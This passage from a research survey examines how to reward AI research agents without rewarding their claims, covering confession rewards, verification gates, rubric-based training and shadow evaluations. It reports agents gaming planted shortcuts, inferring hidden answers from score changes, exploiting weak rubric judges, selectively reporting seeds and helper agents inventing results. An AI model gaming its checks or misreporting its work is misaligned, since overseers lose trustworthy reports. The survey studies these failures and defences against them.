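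A program with access to the contracts caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. That result is weak evidence of how well such programs would do in practice, because Waks and Glocker gave it a rule written for the particular fault in each package. The models had neither the contract nor the rule. Waks and Glocker also wrote all the packages, and the 18 opinions cover only eight pairs. They say a fairer comparison, giving the program and the models the same information, has yet to be run.

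They also haven't tested contracts on an agent that is trying to get its claims approved. They have built parts of the system but only described others, such as enforcing rules for stopping an experiment early. The argument from identical files doesn't depend on any of this, so the case for recording the plan in advance is stronger than the case for any particular contract software.

A contract also can't establish that a conclusion is true, because the agent may run everything it promised, stay within the permitted scope and still misunderstand the result. A fixed decision rule helps with a simple claim such as "the method reduces calibration error", because software can apply the rule to the data. It is much harder to write such a rule for an explanation of why the method works.

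### A separate reward for confessing

Another approach leaves the claim as it is and rewards the agent for honestly reporting what is wrong with it. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI developed this idea in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After the model answers, they ask it for a confession stating how far the answer complied with the letter and spirit of its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer.

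Separating the confession's reward from the answer's reward gives the agent a reason to confess even when the judge rarely notices concealed problems. Suppose an honest confession receives a reward of 1 and a dishonest one receives 0, and the judge notices a concealed problem with probability $q$. The expected reward is 1 for confessing and $1-q$ for concealing, so the agent does better by confessing as long as the judge has some chance of noticing. Now suppose that misbehaviour also reduces the answer's reward by 0.5 whenever the confession or the judge reveals it. The expected total is then 0.5 for confessing and $1-1.5q$ for concealing, so the agent does better by confessing only if the judge catches more than a third of concealed problems.

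Joglekar and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on situations unlike those in its training, looking for invented facts, ignored instructions, scheming and reward hacking. When the model lied or left out its shortcomings in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure would also be low for a model that seldom misbehaved, so it doesn't measure honesty alone.

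Training made the confessions only modestly more honest. The method also assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Joglekar and colleagues found some support for this assumption, mainly in cases of flagrant misbehaviour, where a lie would take more effort to sustain. It may be less likely to hold for subtle problems. Confessing also doesn't stop the misbehaviour, because the answer earns the same reward as before.

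A research agent could earn the two rewards in the same rollout. With $x$ for the work and $c$ for the headline claim, as before, and $z$ for the confession, the trainers would compute

$$R_{\text{work}} = R(x), \qquad R_{\text{confession}} = H(x, c, z)$$

where $H$ measures how honestly $z$ describes the work and the claim. They would apply the first reward only to the tokens of the work and the second only to the tokens of the confession. The reward for the work stays claim-blind. The reward for the confession depends on the claim but, like the support check in the opening section, is neutral between positive and null results.

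Neither reward directly reinforces the claim, so the agent could still write that its method works, then confess that it had tried ten seeds and reported the best. It would earn the full confession reward, but the paper would be misleading. Readers can correct for this only if they get the confession with the paper. The same weights also produce both the claim and the confession, so the spillover described earlier could change the claim for better or worse.

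Agents often write down the information a useful confession would need. In 291 of the 681 runs that Prasad and colleagues counted as gaming, the agent identified the planted shortcut in its own text and presented it as a successful strategy. A confession reward would encourage such an agent to describe the shortcut as a problem.

Related work suggests the habit can carry over to new situations. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, found that agents trained to report misbehaviour they had been told to commit also reported misbehaviour they committed without being told to.

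The judge still has to check the confession against the work, because if it rewarded any plausible-sounding admission, the agent would learn to confess to things it hadn't done. Leaving part of an answer unchecked carries a similar risk, and *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tries to predict when training on checkable rewards teaches a model to bluff. To check a research agent's confession, the judge would need the code and logs, which brings back the difficulty of tracing claims to evidence.

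Confessions also can't reveal a mistake that the agent doesn't know about. Claude Fable 5's completion checker had reported every run as finished, so the model might have sincerely repeated in a confession that the experiments were complete. Likewise, an agent can't confess to copying a number from the wrong line of a results file if it didn't notice the error. A list of expected runs would expose the missing experiments, and a provenance check might catch the wrong number. Confessions are more useful for choices the agent made knowingly, such as reporting only the best seed, especially when it left no record of the other seeds.

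### When the check becomes a target

An agent may learn to game any of these checks if they affect its reward. It could get more reward from Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker by reporting only numbers that are easy to certify, or by having its program print a false result to a log under a well-chosen label. The checker establishes that a file supports a number but doesn't test whether the experiment behind it was sound. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, list the potential for gaming review scores and the difficulty of detecting fabricated descriptions among the risks they encountered while building a research system.

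A contract has the same weakness. Waks and Glocker warn that an agent rewarded for each approved claim could propose narrow studies whose conditions are trivial to meet. Like the safe ideas in the previous section, such studies would earn more on average because they succeed more often. The research could be worthless even if every claim the agent publishes is true and within its permitted scope.

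Developers can instead use the check outside training. A gate blocks finished claims that fail the check, and an audit measures how often claims fail. Neither changes the agent's weights as long as the verdict stays out of the reward. A blocked claim would then earn the same reward as an approved one, so training would not directly teach the agent to get past the gate.

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a tool called ARATEST that could serve as such a gate. Before the tool checks the evidence, someone turns the claim into a precise test that states which quantities to compare, on which cases and by what rule. The tool then reports that the claim holds, that the evidence contradicts it, or that the evidence doesn't settle it. If the claim covers every case in a list, a single failing case contradicts it.

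A test of a claim needs to specify which cases the claim covers. One of the papers that He and colleagues tested claims that, on four named datasets, a new measure predicts a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images better than the standard measure does. On one of these datasets, the new measure has a correlation of 0.956 with accuracy, against 0.522 for the standard measure. On a fifth dataset, the new measure does worse, with a correlation of 0.582 against 0.980, but the paper explicitly excludes that dataset from the claim. A test that used every row in the table would wrongly reject the claim, and a test that ignored the claim's limits would miss an agent that overstated how widely it holds.

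ARATEST found all 553 errors that He and colleagues planted in published tables, and it raised no false alarms on 19 correct tables. Two language-model judges found 342 and 319 of the errors. ARATEST could decide only 40 of 243 real claims from 33 papers and projects; 32 held and eight failed. Two of the failures exposed mistakes in published papers, which their authors confirmed, while four came from errors in converting papers into the tool's format. Because He and colleagues designed the types of test with these claims in view, the tool may cover a smaller share of claims elsewhere.

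Rewarding agents when their claims pass ARATEST could also easily spoil the check, because in He and colleagues' design the research agent writes the test for its own claim. The reward would give the agent a reason to write an undemanding test. If it gains nothing from the verdict, it has less reason to do so, but it could still write a poor test through carelessness, so someone else should check that the test matches the claim.

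Keeping a gate outside training is difficult. If developers train an agent to imitate the papers it wrote that passed, this pushes it on average in the same direction as a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Developers who train ten versions of an agent and keep the one with the best audit score are also selecting for performance on the audit, and some of that version's lead will be due to luck. An agent that can see the verdicts may adapt to them within a single project without any change to its weights, as Anthropic's agents did when they worked out hidden answers from changes in their score.

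Developers can limit this by keeping one audit in reserve. They might use a gate every day to help decide which papers to publish, while a different team applies a separate audit to a random sample and never uses the results to choose training data or versions of the agent. If the gate's pass rate rises but the reserved audit's doesn't, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the gate rather than to write more accurate papers.

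A gate also can't make up for an agent that gets most of its papers wrong. Suppose 84% of papers have an integrity problem, as in Lee and colleagues' study, and the gate blocks 90% of the faulty papers and 5% of the sound ones. Of every 1,000 papers, 84 faulty ones and 152 sound ones would pass, so more than a third of the papers that passed would still be faulty. If only 20% of papers were faulty to begin with, under 3% of those that passed the same gate would be faulty.

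## How much research ability is kept without reward for claims

A gate can stop an agent from publishing a bad paper, but it can't make the agent write a good one. That takes research judgement, which a split reward can teach only indirectly, through the checkable subtasks. Let $A_0$ be the agent's ability before training, $A_{\text{split}}$ its ability after training on checkable subtasks alone, and $A_{\text{claim}}$ its ability after training that also rewards the conclusion. The share of the gain that survives without a reward for claims is

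$$K = \frac{A_{\text{split}} - A_0}{A_{\text{claim}} - A_0}$$

$K$ is 1 if the agent gains as much of the ability in question without reward for the claim as with it, and 0 if it gains none. The closest available measurements come from mathematics and conversation rather than research.

### Checked mathematics and judged conversation

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small model on 5,000 prompts each. They kept the training method fixed and varied the sources of the prompts and the reward. One copy solved competition mathematics problems, and a program gave it a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another copy answered open-ended chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a school science project. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored each response without seeing a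 reference answer.

The table compares these two kinds of training on three starting models. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4, and the score is the win rate, which AlpacaEval adjusts for length. The last column gives $K$, using chat training as a stand-in for training that rewards the conclusion.

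| Starting model | Test | Before training | Checked mathematics | Chat with reward model | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 108% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 59% |
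| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 6% |

Both kinds of training improved mathematics about equally, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Open-ended quality depended much more on which kind of training was used.

The Llama results are probably the better guide for research agents. The Qwen models were base models, not yet trained for conversation. Before training, the smaller one hit the length limit in 25.6% of its Arena-Hard answers, compared with 3.2% after training on checked mathematics, so part of its gain came from learning to finish an answer. The Llama model could already follow instructions, and training it on checked mathematics improved its open-ended answers very little but didn't make them worse. Research agents also start from models that can already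 write, so training them on subtasks may leave their judgement roughly unchanged.

The source of the reward mattered less for mathematics problems than for questions from many fields, mostly science and engineering. On the mathematics problems, replacing the program with the reward model raised the 4-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score from 29.9 to 34.3. On the broader questions, the same change raised it from 35.1 to 47.8. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model can learn more from a judge when good and bad answers differ in more than the final result. Scientific papers differ in many such ways, so leaving the conclusion out of the reward may do more harm in research than in mathematics.

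But some of the chat-trained model's gain may come from writing answers that readers like, not from greater ability. Its reward model and the AlpacaEval judge both favour such answers, so its training resembled its test. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, the chat-trained model's score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9 to 8.9. The chat-trained model still scored higher, but neither evaluation tested whether the preferred answers were more accurate. A split reward is meant to avoid rewarding conclusions for being pleasing, so $K$ may understate how much useful ability is kept.

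### Mixing the two rewards

Developers could also combine the two, using a program to check some of the work and a reward model to judge the rest. Yin and colleagues tried several such combinations on the 4-billion-parameter model. AIME is a harder mathematics competition.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked mathematics | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
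| Chat with reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half each, program checks the mathematics | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half each, reward model scores both (run 1) | 80.6 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 77.0 |
| Half each, reward model scores both (run 2) | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Checked mathematics, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then checked mathematics | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

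The half-and-half run in which a program checked the mathematics is the closest to a hybrid research reward. Yin and colleagues compare it with run 2 and conclude that the program helps a little with mathematics. But run 1, which differed from run 2 only in its random seed, nearly matched the program-checked run on MATH500 and beat it on AIME, so the benefit may be noise. The program-checked run's lower AlpacaEval score is harder to attribute to chance.

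Training on checked mathematics didn't seem to undermine what the hybrid learned from chat. The hybrid was trained on about 2,500 chat prompts and scored 46.5 on AlpacaEval, while a model trained on chat alone, with about 3,000 prompts, scored 46.4. A research agent might likewise learn to write better conclusions from a modest amount of judged work without losing what it learned from checked code.

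The final row is closest to applying a split reward to an existing agent, because the model first learned from judged answers and then trained only on checked ones. The model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, but its Arena-Hard score didn't fall. When the second stage used questions from many fields instead of mathematics alone, AlpacaEval fell only to 60.4. This suggests trainers should vary the checkable subtasks, though each order of training had only one run.

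These models answered a single prompt, without tools or extended reasoning, and the largest had 8 billion parameters. Their chat requests were unrelated to their mathematics problems. A research agent interprets the output of code it has just written, so skill at the subtasks might carry over more strongly to that interpretation. Faraday's lead on scientific papers outside its training field shows that research skills can transfer, but its reward included a score for supporting the published claim.

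### Paying for the plan before the result exists

Trainers can reward some judgement without rewarding a finding if they score the research plan. No experiment has run at that point, so the agent has no result to exaggerate. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B this way using 6,872 machine-learning papers. For each paper, a language model wrote a research goal and a rubric of features that a good plan should have, and another model cut the rubric to ten items. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B had to list each plan's weaknesses before grading it. It credited a rubric item only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of items credited, minus a penalty of 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or omitted the required format.

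Twenty-five experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 new goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgement.

| Question | Judgements that favoured the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which investigates more thoroughly? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
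| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The ICML 2026 version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* added a comparison in which the experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals. A model trained on medical papers also improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, according to a jury of language models.

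This is the best evidence that trainers can teach part of research judgement without rewarding claims. But nobody carried out the plans, so the 73.4% for better results is the experts' forecast. The work on testing ideas by running them showed that experts can find an idea convincing and still be wrong about whether it works.

The rubrics may also reward success indirectly, because they come from papers that conferences accepted. For example, one research goal was to improve the documentation that language models use to operate software tools. Its rubric gives credit for learning by trial and error and for stopping when successive versions of the documentation suggest that further changes would overfit. These look like features of the published method, so an equally good plan that used a different method could score lower. The reward therefore partly teaches the agent to guess the published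 method.

After about 120 training steps, the agent also began to exploit its grader. The frozen copy's scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping pace. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. They used the version from step 100 for the human study, but the experts' low ratings for clarity and feasibility suggest that even its plans had become too complicated.

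### How rubrics go wrong

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured such gaming on medical and scientific questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit and asked three leading models whether the answers met them. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

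| Field and judge | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong judge | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

A separate medical benchmark confirmed that the weak judge's rising scores were misleading. When the model was trained with that judge, its benchmark score peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score kept improving until the end of training.

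The most common mistake, which accounted for a third of all wrongly given credit, was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, a research rubric might require a plan to include a strong baseline and to tune it as carefully as the new method. If the judge gives credit for naming a baseline, the agent can skip the tuning and still earn the reward, and the comparison between the baseline and the new method will be unfair.

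A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, judges with the rubric preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault.

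The reward favored completeness, and quality fell where the reward was weak, as the multitask incentive model predicts. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that the rubrics' imbalance caused the decline, and they trained each version only once. Goel and colleagues set a word limit and chose an early version, which may explain why their experts still preferred the trained model.

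Other researchers are building ways to catch this sooner. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so they can identify when a model starts to exploit each one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 steps, then counts the criteria that only the training judge accepts. Developers could use either approach to test a judge of research plans before relying on it.

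### Sound engineering, rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used two case studies to test how much judgement existing agents have. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call their method shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as conference reviewers. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

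One question was whether developers can measure and control a model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data when nobody yet knows the right answers. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for up to six days, with GPUs, web access and $3,000 of model credits.

The agents handled all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers. The authors found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But when those hypotheses ran into difficulty, the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, took weak results as proof that they were false, and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

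The agents also handled criticism badly. They asked AI reviewers to assess their drafts, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It objected to concluding from six failed signals that no signal can work, which the human reviewer also called a huge leap. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, though both finished with more than half their model credits unspent. They also forgot instructions as the projects went on, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

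Kirgis and colleagues say none of this involved deceptive gaming. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught each one. Before the experiment, seven of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about selective reporting expected the agents to do it. However, David Africa, a co-author who graded the personality paper, thought its results reflected choices made after seeing the data. An agent can report every experiment honestly and still choose its experiments badly.

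A rerun of the tabular-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of the failures. The model spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mainly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one thoroughly. It did find a dataset with real changes over time or place, whereas Claude had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

Two questions are too few to establish how often agents fail, and both companies have since released stronger models. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. But they mainly objected to the agents' reasoning and experimental design, not to differences from their own approaches.

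### Why the agents lacked judgement

One explanation is that training never rewarded judgement. The agents can debug a GPU cluster but can't recognize a weak experiment, so they seem to have been trained with rewards for checkable work. Their reviewers could spot faults, which suggests that the underlying models knew more about good research than the agents applied. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer could drive rapid improvement through reinforcement learning if it judged research reliably. They can't tell whether theirs did, since both papers deserved rejection. If a reviewer gave every paper the same verdict, GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from. The companies haven't disclosed their training rewards, so the agents' behaviour is only indirect evidence for this explanation.

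The agents may instead have had too little practice at long projects. Forgetting instructions and misjudging a six-day deadline have little to do with scientific taste. The same model had produced worse literature reviews and writing in earlier runs without extended reasoning, so more effort reduces some of the weakness. If this explanation is right, a split reward could help considerably, as long as the checkable subtasks came from projects lasting days instead of minutes.

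The limits could also lie in the models themselves, in which case changing the reward would achieve little. The similar failures of Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol fit this explanation, but similar training at the two companies could also explain them.

A later experiment makes it harder to blame the models alone. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) put six agents, including two running on Claude Opus 4.8, in a shared environment called Station, without changing the models' weights. The agents chose their own directions and read one another's findings. A supervising agent made each of them keep to its research plan for a minimum period, and every 50 rounds the agents had to consider whether a human researcher would find their work important.

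Du and Chung took three research questions from conference papers, withheld the findings and turned off web access. Station's reports recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, against 15.4% for Codex running several agents under a central controller. On a question about planning in game-playing networks, Station recovered 75.8% with the supervisor and periodic reflection and 57.9% without them, while Codex recovered 6.1%. Most of Station's lead over Codex on this question therefore came from something else, such as the mix of models or the freedom to pursue separate directions.

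The score counts recovered findings but doesn't subtract false or trivial ones, so a system could raise its score by reporting more findings. Some models may also have been trained on the published papers, although that wouldn't explain why Station did so much better than baselines running on the same models. The agents still spent much of their effort on directions that people would find unpromising, and they often missed the deeper explanations. A better environment evidently helps agents persist, but Du and Chung don't claim to have solved the problem of judgement.

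### The missing comparison

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train one research agent with a reward for its claims and an otherwise identical agent without one. A limited literature search found no such experiment, but it did find several on other tasks that compare rewards for steps with rewards for results.

Two papers suggest that rewarding only the steps is not enough. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), agents gather information over several turns and state what they believe along the way. Rewarding only the accuracy of these beliefs did not improve the agents' final answers on one set of tasks (24.6% correct against 24.5%). On two others, accuracy fell from 18.2% to 14.6% and from 34.0% to 19.7%, because the agents didn't learn when to stop investigating and answer. *Dr.Credit* (2026) studies agents that search for information and write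 reports. Removing the outcome reward from the research turns lowered the average score by 2.3 points, while removing the reward for the steps lowered it by 3.5.

Other experiments show that rewarding only the result also has drawbacks. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the balance between rewarding the steps and rewarding the final answer on logic problems. Models rewarded only for the final answer became worse than before training at abductive reasoning (working out what best explains an observation). Giving the steps a weight of 0.2 was enough to fix this. *SCI-PRM* (2026) reports that rewarding sound steps beat rewarding the final answer by 14.39% on questions about molecules and proteins.

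In all these studies, the final answer could be rewarded for being correct. A new scientific claim usually can't be, so the fair comparison is between a split reward and one based on a judge's opinion of the claim. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) comes closer to research by training agents to test hypotheses on data, but its reward still depends on the conclusion because each turn is rewarded for verifiable progress towards the findings.

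A direct comparison could start with copies of one capable agent. One group would train on code, reproduction and forecasts. A second would train on the same subtasks plus a reviewer model's score for the finished paper. A third would train on the subtasks plus a check that the evidence supports the claim. An untrained copy would supply $A_0$. Every group would get the same tasks and the same total compute, including the judges' compute. Each would also need several training runs, because chance differences between runs could otherwise look like an effect of the reward.

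The test problems should come from outside the training fields. Some could be unpublished questions, as in the shadow evaluations. For others, the researchers could build datasets and put an effect in half of them, so that they know the correct answers. An agent that habitually reports an effect, or habitually reports none, would then be wrong on about half of these datasets.

Experts would compare papers on the same question without knowing how each agent was trained, and would grade the choice of experiments separately from the interpretation. If experts truly prefer one group's papers 60% of the time, a study would need about 194 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they prefer them 70% of the time, it would need about 47. Each comparison requires two papers, at up to $3,000 each, so the papers would cost up to about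 $1.2 million in the first case and $280,000 in the second, excluding training and reviewers.

Other people would audit the claims in every paper by tracing each number to the run that produced it and repeating the decisive experiments. They would need records of what the code did as well as the agent's account, because *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that a logged summary can differ from what ran. The audit matters because rewarding impressive papers could raise both the experts' grades and the number of false claims.

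If the experts graded the split-reward papers as highly as the others and the auditors found fewer false claims in them, developers would have little reason to reward claims. If the experts preferred the papers from agents rewarded for claims, and the auditors found those papers just as accurate, leaving claims out of the reward would have reduced the agents' research ability. If no trained group did much better than the untrained copy, the reward would probably not be what limits these agents.
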